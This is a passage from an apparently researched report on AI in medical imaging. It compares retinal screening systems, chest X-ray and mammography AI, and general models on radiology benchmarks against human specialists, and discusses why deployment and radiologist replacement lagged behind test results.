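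*Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease* (De Fauw, Ledsam et al., 2018) describes the resulting system. One neural network turns the raw scan into a map of 15 types of tissue and image fault. A second network uses the map to recommend an urgent, semi-urgent or routine referral, or observation only. The researchers split the work because the same disease looks different in scans from different machines. If a hospital buys a new scanner, only the first network should need retraining.

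DeepMind's researchers trained the first network on 877 scans, in which people had marked the tissue by hand on about three of the 128 slices. They trained the second on 14,884 scans from 7,621 patients. They then tested the system on 997 other patients, using each patient's later medical records to determine the correct answer. Four retina specialists and four optometrists judged the same cases twice, first from the scan alone and then, at least two weeks later, with a photograph of the retina and the patient's notes as well.

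The system chose the wrong referral for 5.5% of patients. Working from the scan alone, the two best specialists were wrong for 6.7% and 6.8%, too close to the system's rate to rule out chance. The other six did significantly worse than the system. When the specialists also had the photograph and notes, five of the eight came close to the accuracy the system had achieved with only the scan. The system never recommended observation alone for a patient who needed an urgent referral.

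This was a strong result against a demanding human baseline. But each of the four referral groups made up about a quarter of the test patients, so a clinic with a different mix would see a different overall error rate. The study also used past cases, so it could not show whether using the system would save anyone's sight.

Changing the scanner caused a much larger problem, as the next table shows. De Fauw and colleagues call the test on the Zeiss machine a feasibility study because they had only 61 scans.

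| Scanner | Test scans | Error rate before retraining | Extra hand-marked scans | Error rate after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topcon (the original) | 997 | 5.5% | | |
| Heidelberg Spectralis | 116 | 46.6% | 152 | 3.4% |
| Zeiss Cirrus | 61 | 16.4% | 6 | 9.8% |

Retraining the first network fixed the problem on the Heidelberg machine, as the system was designed to allow. But a hospital that installed the original system on that scanner would have got the wrong referral for nearly half its patients.

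### What happened to the eye system

DeepMind said at the time that the research would have to become a product and pass clinical trials and regulatory approval before doctors could use it. If that succeeded, Moorfields could use the product free for five years. DeepMind's health team then moved to Google Health, and Moorfields Eye Hospital's *DeepMind Updates* (2019) records that the hospital transferred its agreements there in 2019. In the Association of Optometrists' article *Beautiful mind* (2019), Keane compared the system to a record-breaking "concept car" that still had to become a vehicle people could use.

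By February 2025 the system was still not in routine use. Keane told Jones that a published algorithm is essentially experimental code. Before a hospital can rely on it, someone has to rewrite and document it as a medical device, run studies in several regions and get regulatory approval. A company, rather than an eye hospital, then has to sell it and support its customers. It is also unclear who should pay. Keane expects the National Health Service to want strong evidence that such a system improves health or saves money.

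In May 2025 Moorfields, University College London and Topcon's healthcare business launched a company, Cascader, to develop AI algorithms for eye care. Moorfields BRC's *New company launched to advance AI-driven eyecare* describes these algorithms as "currently used for research purposes only". DeepMind and Moorfields had taken about two years to build a system that matched specialists on a test, but more than six years later it was still not available to patients as a product.

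### What moved from games to medicine

AlphaGo and the eye study both used neural networks and involved some of the same people. Demis Hassabis, a founder of DeepMind, and George van den Driessche co-wrote the 2016 AlphaGo paper and the eye study. AlphaGo itself was not used in the eye study, and the study's system does not search through possible moves or practise against itself. The network that maps the tissue, an important part of the method, came from medicine. It is a version of U-Net, which Olaf Ronneberger, one of the study's two senior authors, had published in 2015 for biomedical images.

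IBM reused more of its game software in medicine than DeepMind did, because Watson's framework for generating and scoring answers was not specific to *Jeopardy!*. But a quiz clue has one correct answer that is already written down, while the best treatment for a particular patient may not be in any document.

### What a game supplies and a clinic does not

The rules of Go are the same everywhere, so a program that plays well in one place plays well in any other, but hospitals keep changing their equipment and software. A new record system cut Oncology Expert Advisor off from current patients, and a new scanner raised the error rate of DeepMind's system more than eightfold. IBM and the producers of *Jeopardy!* could agree to leave out clues with pictures or sound, which Watson could not handle, but a hospital cannot turn away patients its software can't handle, though it can send them to a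 doctor instead.

AlphaZero could generate as many practice games as its hardware allowed, and the rules of the game determined who won each one. No program can generate real patients. IBM's hypothetical cancer cases resemble self-play, but they provide no comparable result to learn from because a treatment can't be tested on an invented patient.

AI systems can learn without unlimited practice, however. Watson mastered *Jeopardy!* from a finite archive of old clues, and DeepMind's eye system learned from fewer than 15,000 patient scans. Both had a large set of past cases with reliable answers. Ferrucci and colleagues could run more than 5,500 experiments in three years partly because they could use the archive to check whether each change had helped.

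A game also ends with a clear result. For the eye scans, the researchers had to work out the right answer from what doctors learned later. They could not just have asked experts, since the eight in the study agreed on only 63.5% of cases even with all the information. Cancer treatment is even harder to judge, because the outcome may take years to appear and nobody can see how the same patient would have done on another drug. This is probably why studies of Watson for Oncology measured agreement with doctors, which researchers could check at once.

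Mistakes in games do little harm. AlphaZero could lose any number of training games and waste only computation, and Watson could stay silent when its confidence was low. In medicine, missing an eye disease can lead to rapid loss of sight. De Fauw and colleagues therefore gave more penalty points to worse mistakes, and their system scored better than every expert. But a good average score does not determine who is responsible for an individual error, and Keane asks who would face the lawsuit if someone in Brazil went blind.

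The harm that errors can do to patients best explains why the eye system stalled after matching specialists, because that risk is why it needed trials and approvals that a Go program never needs. IBM's treatment advice program had a problem earlier on, because it lacked reliable answers to learn from. The MD Anderson project is weaker evidence for either explanation, since bad purchasing and outdated software could have made a good program fail too.

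### One model for games and case notes

An essay published by O'Reilly after AlphaGo's win over Lee described Deep Blue, Watson and AlphaGo as single-purpose machines, and noted that Watson needed tuning for each new field. General language models need much less tuning. The same model can choose a chess move, answer an examination question and read a patient's notes, because each task can be written as text. These models play chess poorly, however, so being able to attempt a task does not guarantee skill at it.

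Language models are also much easier to try than DeepMind's eye system, which a hospital cannot casually install. Anyone can type a case into ChatGPT, though Keane strongly advises against it. In his interview with Jones, he still bets that it would give "a very good differential diagnosis" for a 46-year-old man with sudden, painless loss of vision in one eye and bleeding in the retina. But in that example someone has already examined the eye and found the bleeding, whereas DeepMind's system had to find the disease in the scan itself.

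## Reading retinal photographs: from parity in 2016 to routine screening

Software that reads ordinary photographs of the retina has reached patients, though few in the United States, while DeepMind's eye system has not. The software builds on work with ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs released in 2009. In the annual ImageNet contest, which began in 2010, programs sorted pictures into 1,000 categories. A program could name five categories for each picture and was marked correct if the right one was among them.

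AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) bases its beginner level on five people who tried the task without training and had a median score of 81%, or a 19% error rate. Its trained level comes from one annotator, who practised on a few hundred pictures and then got 5.1% of 1,500 test pictures wrong. The best program had an error rate of 28.2% in 2010. AlexNet, a neural network, cut that to 15.3% in 2012, passing the untrained median. In 2015 another network, ResNet, reached about 4.5% and passed the annotator.

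Both human baselines are uncertain. The best of the five untrained people scored 89%, which AlexNet did not match. The upper baseline, the annotator's error rate, comes from a test of 1,500 pictures and has a standard error of about 0.6 points, as large as the gap between the annotator and ResNet. The three-year estimate could be off by a year or so, but programs improved so quickly that they are unlikely to have taken much longer to go from the lower baseline to the upper one.

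### Why the answer key is a panel of doctors

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the blood vessels of the retina caused by high blood sugar. It is the leading cause of blindness among working-age American adults, according to Healthcare Innovation's *FDA permits marketing of artificial intelligence-based device* (2018). Treatment works best early, but *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports that fewer than half of patients with diabetes have their eyes examined as often as recommended. Photographs make screening easier because a clinic assistant can take them and an expert elsewhere can read them.

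Graders look for microaneurysms (tiny bulges in the vessels), bleeding, and exudates (deposits leaked from damaged vessels). They then place the eye on a five-step scale: none, mild, moderate, severe or proliferative (fragile new vessels are growing). They also check for macular oedema, swelling of the central retina. A flat photograph doesn't show swelling directly, so graders treat exudates near the centre as a sign of it. Disease is "referable" if it is moderate or worse, or if there is macular oedema, because these patients need closer attention than a yearly check.

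Separating mild from moderate disease takes judgement, and experts often disagree. In Google's retinal study, *Development and Validation of a Deep Learning Algorithm* (Gulshan, Peng and colleagues, 2016), eight ophthalmologists graded the same photographs. All eight agreed on 85.6% of the images without referable disease but on only 19.6% of those with it. Gulshan and colleagues therefore scored the program against the majority vote, because a score based on one doctor's grades would have depended on which doctor Google picked.

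Because the answer key was the panel's majority vote, a program that detected subtle disease most of the panel had missed would be marked wrong, so the study could not show that a program was better than the panel as a whole. The panel members also served as the human baseline, and because each had a vote in the answer key, they had a slight advantage over the program.

### From ImageNet to retinas

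Google used Inception-v3, a neural network designed to recognise objects. The network combines neighbouring pixels into small features and then combines those into larger ones. For each training picture, the training procedure compares the network's output with the known answer and slightly adjusts the network's 22 million settings to reduce the error. Training usually starts with random settings, but Google started with those Inception-v3 had already learned from ImageNet and trained it further on retinal photographs. This saved time and made the final program more accurate, probably because edges and textures matter in both kinds of picture.

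Google trained its system on 128,175 photographs from three Indian eye hospitals and EyePACS, an American screening network. Fifty-four ophthalmologists and senior trainees graded the photographs, each of which received three to seven grades. Accuracy stopped improving at about 60,000 images, so Google had more than enough pictures of this kind, though Gulshan and colleagues thought pictures from new clinics might still help.

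Gulshan and colleagues tested the program on two sets of photographs. EyePACS-1 had 9,963 images that American screening sites took in 2015 with a variety of cameras. Messidor-2 had 1,748 images, up to eleven years old, that three French hospitals took with one model of camera. Other research groups had already used Messidor-2, so it allowed a comparison with earlier programs. The researchers chose two thresholds in advance, one to match the specificity of ophthalmologists and one to miss as little disease as possible.

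| Test set | Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| EyePACS-1 | High specificity | 90.3% | 98.1% |
| EyePACS-1 | High sensitivity | 97.5% | 93.4% |
| Messidor-2 | High specificity | 87.0% | 98.5% |
| Messidor-2 | High sensitivity | 96.1% | 93.9% |

In EyePACS-1, 683 of the 8,788 usable images showed referable disease. With the high-specificity threshold, the program missed 66 of these and raised 150 false alarms. With the high-sensitivity threshold, it missed about 17 and raised about 535 false alarms.

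These results exclude 1,158 EyePACS-1 images (12%) that the panel considered too poor to grade fully. When the program also had to pick out unusable images for referral, as it would in a clinic, its specificity at the high-sensitivity threshold fell from 93.4% to 84.0%.

### Did the crossing take twenty years, ten or one?

Gardner, Keating and colleagues seem to have written the first program to detect diabetic retinopathy, which they described in *Automatic detection of diabetic retinopathy using an artificial neural network* (1996). They trained a small neural network on 179 images and compared its answers on 301 images with those of one ophthalmologist. The table shows their result, three later ones and Google's.

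| Year | Sensitivity | Specificity | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 88.4% | 83.5% | 301 images, one ophthalmologist |
| 2007 | 86.2% | 76.8% | 14,406 images, any disease against none |
| 2013 | 96.8% | 59.4% | Messidor-2 |
| 2016 | 93.8% | 72.2% | Messidor-2 |
| 2016 (Google) | 96.1% | 93.9% | Messidor-2 |
| 2016 (Google) | 97.5% | 93.4% | EyePACS-1 |

The early tests in the table are hard to compare because they used different images and different definitions of disease, and each team chose its own threshold. The apparent decline in performance over those years therefore doesn't show that programs got worse. The Messidor-2 rows are easier to compare because their sensitivities are similar. On that set, the share of healthy images that set off a false alarm fell from 40.6% in 2013 to 6.1% in Google's study. Even this comparison is inexact, since the teams used different reference standards.

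Michael Abràmoff's team, which had produced the 2013 result, also improved its program by rebuilding it with networks inspired by AlexNet. Specificity rose to 87% with no loss of sensitivity, according to *Artificial intelligence for early detection of diabetes mellitus complications via retinal imaging*. Shortly before Google's study, the winning entry in a public Kaggle contest graded retinopathy about as well as an ophthalmologist who had looked at the patient's other eye instead.

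Johnson's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy* sets the bar for expert level at the average of 14 ophthalmologists from three papers, which is 82% sensitivity and 95% specificity. Google's program beat that average on both measures at one threshold, with 90.3% sensitivity and 98.1% specificity. Its best-known figures come from another threshold, where sensitivity was higher than the doctors' average, at 97.5%, but specificity was lower, at 93.4%. The average is rough because the 14 doctors judged different images under different conditions, but 2016 is a reasonable date for parity.

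Johnson concludes that the crossing took "around ten years", but the dates she gives, 1996 and 2016, are twenty years apart. She may have been counting from the 2007 program, which would give nine years. Google's project alone took less than a year, from the first grading in May 2015 to the final tests in early 2016, but that count, like AlphaZero's four hours, leaves out the earlier research.

Even the twenty-year figure does not cover the whole range of human skill. The 1996 program already had a higher sensitivity than Johnson's average expert but fell short on specificity. No study in this series measured how well an untrained person reads a retina, so the twenty years can't be compared with ImageNet's three.

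### How IDx-DR reached the market

The first retinal program authorised in the United States was IDx-DR, made by Abràmoff's company, IDx. Unlike Google's program, IDx-DR has separate detectors for microaneurysms, bleeding and exudates, and another algorithm combines their findings into a decision. A further algorithm checks each photograph's quality within seconds, so the operator can retake a poor one while the patient is still in the chair.

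The trial that led to authorisation enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known retinopathy at ten primary care offices. Existing office staff took the photographs after four hours of training. For the reference standard, certified photographers took wider, stereoscopic pictures as well as OCT scans, and a specialist reading centre in Wisconsin graded them.

Abràmoff and colleagues could analyse 819 of the participants. IDx-DR flagged 173 of the 198 who had more than mild disease, including all 16 with proliferative disease, and cleared 556 of the other 621. After adjusting for the extra high-risk patients recruited, they calculated a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%. The company had discussed targets of 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Specificity was well above its target, but the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity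 runs from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true sensitivity could be below 85%.

An almost identical version of IDx-DR had reached 97% sensitivity in the laboratory. Sensitivity was ten points lower in the trial, partly because the photographers were less experienced and partly because the test was stricter. The reference pictures covered more than twice as much of the retina as the photographs IDx-DR analyzed, and they could reveal swelling that those flat photographs could not. In earlier studies that used the same grading standard, ophthalmologists who examined the eye directly caught only 33% to 73% of cases. The trial did not compare IDx-DR with ophthalmologists, so it does not show that IDx-DR outperforms them.

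In April 2018, less than two years after Google's paper, the FDA allowed IDx to sell the system. It was the first authorised device to give a screening decision "without need for a clinician to also interpret the image", as Reuters put it in *U.S. FDA approves AI device to detect diabetic eye disease* (2018). But the trial had measured accuracy, and nobody yet knew whether patients who had the AI examination would keep more of their sight.

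### Payment and use in the United States

Payment took longer to arrange. *A reimbursement framework for artificial intelligence in healthcare* records that the American Diabetes Association first supported autonomous AI examinations in its 2020 standards of care. In January 2021 the examination got its own billing code, 92229. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, set the price at $45.36, while the median price private insurers negotiated was $127.81, according to Norman's *As AI eye exams prove their worth, lessons for future tech emerge*. Clinics generally pay the manufacturer a subscription or licence fee out of this income, so a small practice with few diabetic patients may not recover its costs.

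The latest national figures show that AI is rarely used to detect diabetic retinopathy in the US. Shah, Sokol and colleagues (2024), in *Use of Artificial Intelligence-Based Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy in the US*, searched the records of almost five million patients with diabetes at 62 healthcare organisations. Hutton (2024), in *Study examines the use of AI–based detection of diabetic retinopathy*, reports that 3,440 of them had an AI examination between 2021 and 2023. That is about 0.07%, though Hutton's article gives 0.09%. The annual rate was 58 per 100,000 patients in 2021 and 58.6 in 2023. Over the same period, use of traditional remote imaging, in which a person reads the photograph, nearly tripled.

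These figures probably understate use somewhat. The database is not a representative sample of the country, and billing codes miss any examination that a clinic did not bill. Not every patient was eligible, since IDx-DR is only for adults without a previous diagnosis of retinopathy. But even if only one patient in ten had been eligible, the share among eligible patients would still have been below 1%. The review *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* cites the manufacturer's report that more than 1,000 clinics have IDx-DR, but that is weak evidence of how often they use it.

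The lack of a billing code cannot explain why the rate stayed flat after 2021. Hutton lists the remaining obstacles as cost, low awareness and the difficulty of fitting the examination into a clinic's routine.

### Google's system in Thai clinics

Google's own program ran into practical problems in Thailand that the 2016 study could not have revealed. According to Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy*, the program matched retina specialists in a prospective study at several screening sites, but it rejected 8% to 39% of images as too poor to read. Bad lighting spoiled photographs, weak internet connections delayed screening, and the new steps disrupted the clinics' work.

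Unreadable photographs can overload a referral service even when the program is accurate on readable ones. Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 patients, 80 of whom have referable disease, and sends everyone with an unreadable photograph to a specialist. If the program is as accurate on readable images as it was on EyePACS-1 and 8% of patients have unreadable photographs, the clinic refers about 210 people. If 39% do, it refers about 475, most of them only because their photographs were unreadable.

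Ignoring unreadable photographs would be dangerous, however. In the IDx-DR trial, 10 of the 33 people whose photographs the system could not read had more than mild disease. Only 4% of participants had unreadable photographs, partly because operators could retake pictures several times and use eye drops to widen the pupil. Almost a quarter of patients needed the drops.

Ordinary American clinics may do worse than the trial. MDedge's *Study of AI for Retina Disease Finds Many Unusable Images* reports on research at Temple University in Philadelphia, where photographs from nine primary care settings were three times as likely to be unusable as those from two eye clinics. This is a problem for AI screening, which has the most promise in primary care.

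### Trials with patients

Two randomised trials suggest that the main benefit of an AI examination may be speed. *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* (Wolf, Channa and colleagues, 2024) compared an AI examination at the diabetes clinic with the usual referral to an eye specialist. Every young person offered the AI examination completed it, compared with 22% of those referred to a specialist. A large gap was to be expected because the first group was already at the clinic and the second had to make a separate trip.

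A trial in Rwanda tested the effect of speed more directly. The review *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* describes how researchers screened 827 patients with AI and randomised the 275 who needed referral either to get the AI result immediately or to wait for a human grader. In the first group, 51.5% went to their referral appointment, compared with 39.6% in the second. The difference was barely statistically significant (P = 0.048), and nearly half of the patients who got an immediate result still did not go.

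The 2026 findings are similar, but the evidence is weaker because it does not come from randomised trials. In *Autonomous AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening at primary care*, Leong, Wolf and colleagues (2026) followed 3,745 adults at Johns Hopkins primary care sites and found that AI screening was associated with more at-risk patients reaching eye care. *AI-Assisted Diagnostic Tool Shown to Reduce Eye Care Disparities* (Johns Hopkins Medicine, 2026) reports that, in a related exploratory study, African American patients were more likely to get a referral if they had AI screening. More referrals are not always better, since in the study by Leong and colleagues patients were also referred when a photograph failed. Clinics that chose to adopt AI may also have differed from the rest in other ways.

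### Countries that already screen everyone

None of these studies measured blindness. The best evidence that mass screening saves sight comes from England, whose national programme began in 2003 with human graders. Retinal Physician reports that by 2009–10, diabetic retinopathy was no longer the leading cause of certified blindness among working-age adults there, for the first time in at least fifty years. AI did not contribute to this change, though better treatment may have.

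Software can help with national screening before it can match an ophthalmologist. Scotland was able to start using automated triage in 2011, five years before programs reached that level, because the software only had to set aside clearly healthy eyes. Singapore has since deployed an AI system nationally, with people checking part of its work. In England, where the programme screens 2.2 million people a year, human graders still do the routine reading.

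Buyers also must choose between products that differ widely. A comparison of seven programs on images from 23,724 American veterans found sensitivities from 51% to 86%, and most of the programs did no better than human graders. A larger London test, published in 2025, ran eight of the 25 eligible commercial systems on about 200,000 screening visits. Their sensitivity for proliferative disease was between 95.8% and 99.5%, compared with 96.4% for the human graders who read the images first. Participation was voluntary, and companies with weaker products had a reason not to enter them.

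The eight London systems differed much more in their false alarm rates, which ranged from 4.3% to 61.4% among patients with no visible disease. Across England, the best system would spare human graders about 1.7 million of the 2.2 million yearly screenings, while the worst would spare them 572,000.

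## Radiology: a forecast of replacement and what followed

Around the time Google published its retinal study in late 2016, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton made a much broader prediction about medical images. Hinton, who had helped build AlexNet, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". Radiologists are the doctors who interpret X-rays and other scans. Halamka and Cerrato quote his reason, that deep learning (the use of many-layered neural networks) would obviously outperform radiologists within five years. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) adds that Hinton allowed ten years at most. Kawthalkar, in *Should I have become a radiologist?*, dates the remark to 24 November 2016, so even the longer deadline has now passed.

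The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the audience, separates Hinton's prediction about how well software would read images from his advice about how many doctors to train. The advice follows from the prediction only if reading images is most of a radiologist's job and the number of images stays roughly the same.

Hinton has since revised his view. According to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*, he told Lohr (2025), for the *New York Times* article *Your A.I. Radiologist Will Not Be With You Soon*, that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. He said he was wrong about the timing but not the direction, and he now expects AI and radiologists to interpret most images together. This explanation defends his prediction, but it doesn't justify his advice to stop training radiologists, because they would still be needed to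 work with the software.

### Jobs, training places and pay since 2016

Radiologists are in greater demand than when Hinton spoke. The Mayo Clinic in Minnesota has increased its radiology staff by 55% since 2016, to 400, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner's prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*. Deena Mousa's essay *AI isn't replacing radiologists* (2025) reports that programmes across the United States offered a record 1,208 radiology training places in 2025, 4% more than the year before, and that vacancy rates for radiologists were at an all-time high.

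The Royal College of Radiologists estimated in its 2024 census that Britain had 29% fewer radiologists than it needed. This shortfall is based on the college's estimate of need, not on a count of advertised jobs. Technologists who operate the scanners are also in short supply. The San Francisco Bay Area is 600 short, according to *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* (Jones, 2026).

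Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that American radiologists earned an average of $571,000 in 2025. Mousa cites a different survey, in which the average was $520,000, 48% higher than in 2015. American consumer prices rose by about 36% over those ten years, so most of the increase was inflation. Still, pay did not fall, and it probably would have if hospitals had needed fewer radiologists.

The American College of Radiology expects the supply of radiologists to grow by 26% over the next 30 years, or about 0.8% a year. This may not be enough. NIH's *Machine learning analysis of CT scans* (2026) notes that the number of radiologists has already failed to keep up with the use of computed tomography (CT), which builds a three-dimensional picture from X-rays.

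### CheXNet and the hospital in the picture

A year after Hinton's forecast, Pranav Rajpurkar and colleagues at Stanford announced a program called CheXNet that they said detected pneumonia better than radiologists. It estimated the probability of pneumonia from one frontal chest X-ray. Like Google's retinal program, it was a neural network first trained on ImageNet. The team then trained it on a public collection of 112,120 X-rays from 30,805 patients at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center.

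The labels on those X-rays came from software that other researchers wrote, rather than from doctors labelling the images for the purpose. The software searched the original radiology reports for mentions of 14 conditions, including pneumonia. It could misread a report, and the report itself could be wrong or vague. Pneumonia is especially hard to identify because it shows up as a pale patch that can also be fluid or a collapsed part of the lung. The radiologist Luke Oakden-Rayner examined the images and argued that many labels did not match them.

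For the human comparison, four Stanford radiologists read 420 of the X-rays. The researchers used the F1 score, which combines sensitivity with precision (the share of flagged cases that really have the disease):

F1 = 2 × precision × sensitivity / (precision + sensitivity)

CheXNet scored 0.435 and the radiologists averaged 0.387, although one of the four scored 0.442. There was no independent answer key, so the team scored CheXNet and each radiologist against the other four. The result therefore shows that CheXNet agreed with the radiologists slightly more than they agreed with each other, but not whose diagnoses were correct. The radiologists also worked without the patient's history or earlier X-rays, which they would normally have.

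In 2018 John Zech and colleagues tested how well such a network worked on X-rays from a new hospital. They trained one on X-rays from the NIH and from Mount Sinai, a New York hospital. The area under its ROC curve was 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two places, but 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana University.

The network had probably learned to recognise the hospital as well as the disease. About 34% of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of those from the NIH. A network could identify which of the two an X-ray came from more than 99.9% of the time, using cues such as the metal markers that technicians place in the picture. A program that ignored the lungs and gave every Mount Sinai X-ray a high score and every NIH X-ray a low one would have an area under the curve of about 0.86 on the combined set. The same method would be useless on X-rays from Indiana.

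Zech's team checked this explanation by choosing training X-rays so that both hospitals had the same rate of pneumonia. The network then did about as well on X-rays from Indiana as on those from the original hospitals. The problem is hard to notice without such a test, because new X-rays from the training hospitals contain the same misleading cues.

### The MASAI mammography trial

Breast screening has produced much better evidence. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every mammogram (breast X-ray), a practice called double reading. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial tested whether software could safely reduce that work. As *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes, a program called Transpara estimated each woman's risk of cancer from her mammogram. One radiologist then read each low- or intermediate-risk scan and two read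 each high-risk scan, all with the software's help.

Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported or standard reading, and later excluded 19. The table gives group sizes from The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, detection rates from *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, and the remaining results from Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*. Interval cancers are cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed between screenings, or within two years of a woman's last one.

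| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

AI support reduced the number of readings by 44.2%. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of scans went to a single radiologist. A hundred women therefore needed about 110 readings instead of 200.

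*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an interim analysis of the trial's first 80,033 women, which found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without it, a difference just short of statistical significance (P = 0.052). But in the full trial, screening detected 29% more cancers in the AI group, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (P = 0.0021).

The main question was whether fewer readings would lead to more missed cancers. The researchers had decided in advance that AI would meet the standard if they could rule out an interval cancer rate more than 20% higher than with standard reading. The rate with AI was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. AI met the standard, but the trial did not show that it reduces interval cancers.

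The rates in the table imply that the AI group's higher sensitivity reflects about 75 more cancers found at screening but only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Most of the extra cancers would probably have been found at a later screening or would never have caused harm. Finding a cancer earlier may help the patient, but finding a harmless one leads to needless treatment. Counting cancers at the women's next screening would help separate the two, since earlier detection should leave fewer to find. MASAI has not shown whether AI support prevents deaths.

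Another Swedish trial, ScreenTrustCAD, came closer to testing whether software could replace radiologists. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that software working alone detected 98% as many cancers as two radiologists (confidence interval 93% to 104%). But a panel of radiologists discussed the scans the software flagged.

### From one disease to 146 findings

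A radiologist reading an abdominal CT scan has to check many organs for many conditions, while a mammogram reader looks mainly for one disease. In September 2026 Alibaba's DAMO Academy and a hospital in Zhejiang, China, published a system for this broader task. *RADAR* describes training it on more than 400,000 scans without asking doctors to mark any of them. The system learned from the hospital's existing reports by matching what the radiologist had written about each organ to that part of the scan. It looks for 146 findings in 18 organs and other structures.

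In a test on 300 patients, RADAR's average performance was better than that of 23 of 26 radiologists. The three who did better were all senior, according to 澎湃新闻's *首个专家级通用医疗影像AI登上《科学》* (2026), a Chinese news report. RADAR therefore beat all 15 junior radiologists and 8 of the 11 senior ones. When the radiologists used RADAR, their sensitivity rose by about 10% and their reading time fell by 30.7%.

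RADAR's performance also seems to drop less at new hospitals than the pneumonia network's did. 新智元's *Hinton错了！中国AI登顶Science，全球首个专家级通用影像AI来了* (2026) gives an average area under the curve of 0.913 on 39,160 scans from the hospital where it was developed and about 0.895 at eight outside centres. The comparison is inexact because the outside centres covered between 68 and 136 of the findings. All these tests used past scans. Qazinform's *Alibaba's AI detects cancer from CT scans* reports that the developers still say RADAR is for research only and needs prospective studies.

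Xiao Wenbo, who heads radiology at the Zhejiang hospital, worries about junior doctors, who can write reports close to a senior's standard with AI but fall back to a junior's standard without it. She wants them to read each scan before they see the software's answer. If she is right, good software makes careful training more important, contrary to Hinton's advice.

### General models on difficult cases

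RADAR and Transpara are specialised systems, but general models such as GPT-5 can also accept images. In *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025) tested five general models in August 2025 on 50 difficult cases, each with one correct diagnosis that a reader could make from the image alone. An exact answer earned one point and a partly correct one earned half a point.

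| Reader | Date tested | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Four qualified radiologists | 2025 | 83% |
| Four trainees | 2025 | 45% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | August 2025 | 29% |
| o3 | August 2025 | 23% |
| Grok 4 | August 2025 | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | 1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro, web version | November 2025 | 51% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro, average of three runs | November 2025 | 57% |

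The last two rows come from a follow-up by Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025), *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*. The best score by a general model rose by more than 20 points in about three months.

The claim that Gemini passed the trainees is less certain than the title suggests. The original paper also reports that the trainees scored 57% on CT, 58% on magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) and 53% on X-rays, which cannot average to 45%. Weighted by the number of cases, the average is 56%, which would put Gemini 3.0 Pro slightly below the trainees on one measure and level with them on the other. GPT-5 was well below them either way.

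The same group has since built a second version with 200 cases and tested 16 models, including some from 2026. The new scoring, described in The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, gives full points for a confident correct answer, deducts the same number for a confident wrong answer, and gives zero for "I don't know". Radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000, and the best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 758.

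On accuracy alone, Gemini 3 Pro came close to the radiologists. The published 2025 figures for general models are therefore out of date, but no model has outperformed qualified radiologists on either version of the test. On the newer version, radiologists still lead largely because they are better at knowing when to leave a case to someone else. That skill matters in a hospital, where a colleague can take over a case that whoever reads the scan first admits is too hard.

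Other tests show that the models' weakness is in seeing the disease. *ABRA* (2026) had models operate the software that radiologists use to view scans. Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked findings on the scan successfully every time when researchers supplied the correct ones, but only 2% of the time when it had to find them itself. The best model found and marked them 25% of the time. The benchmark includes no human scores for comparison.

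A specialised model may be further ahead. Harrison.ai reports in *Harrison.ai Releases Harrison.Rad 1.5* (2026) that, in the company's own test, its model scored 86.5 on the short cases in the British radiologists' qualifying exam, where the pass mark averaged 73.2. It says no other model it tested passed. It also reports that a version of the model passed only 24.3% of papers in an older format of the exam, so the result depends heavily on the format.

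### Why radiologists kept their jobs

For most of the decade, radiology software was too narrow to replace anyone. By early 2026 the FDA had authorised about 1,400 medical devices that use AI, about three-quarters of them for radiology, according to El Espectador's *La IA no sustituirá a los radiólogos, pero cambiará drásticamente su trabajo*. But a tool that finds only bleeding in the brain leaves a radiologist to look for everything else. DAMO Academy's researchers say that each single-disease model took them at least two years. This narrowness explains why hospitals could not replace radiologists in 2021, but it will no longer explain why hospitals keep them if systems like RADAR do as well in practice as they have in tests.

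Besides reading images, radiologists decide which scan a patient needs, discuss results with other doctors and perform procedures such as biopsies. Mousa cites a study of three hospitals in which radiologists spent only 36% of their time interpreting images. The other duties can explain why the profession survived but not why it grew, since software that took over all the interpretation would let a hospital do the same work with about a third fewer radiologists.

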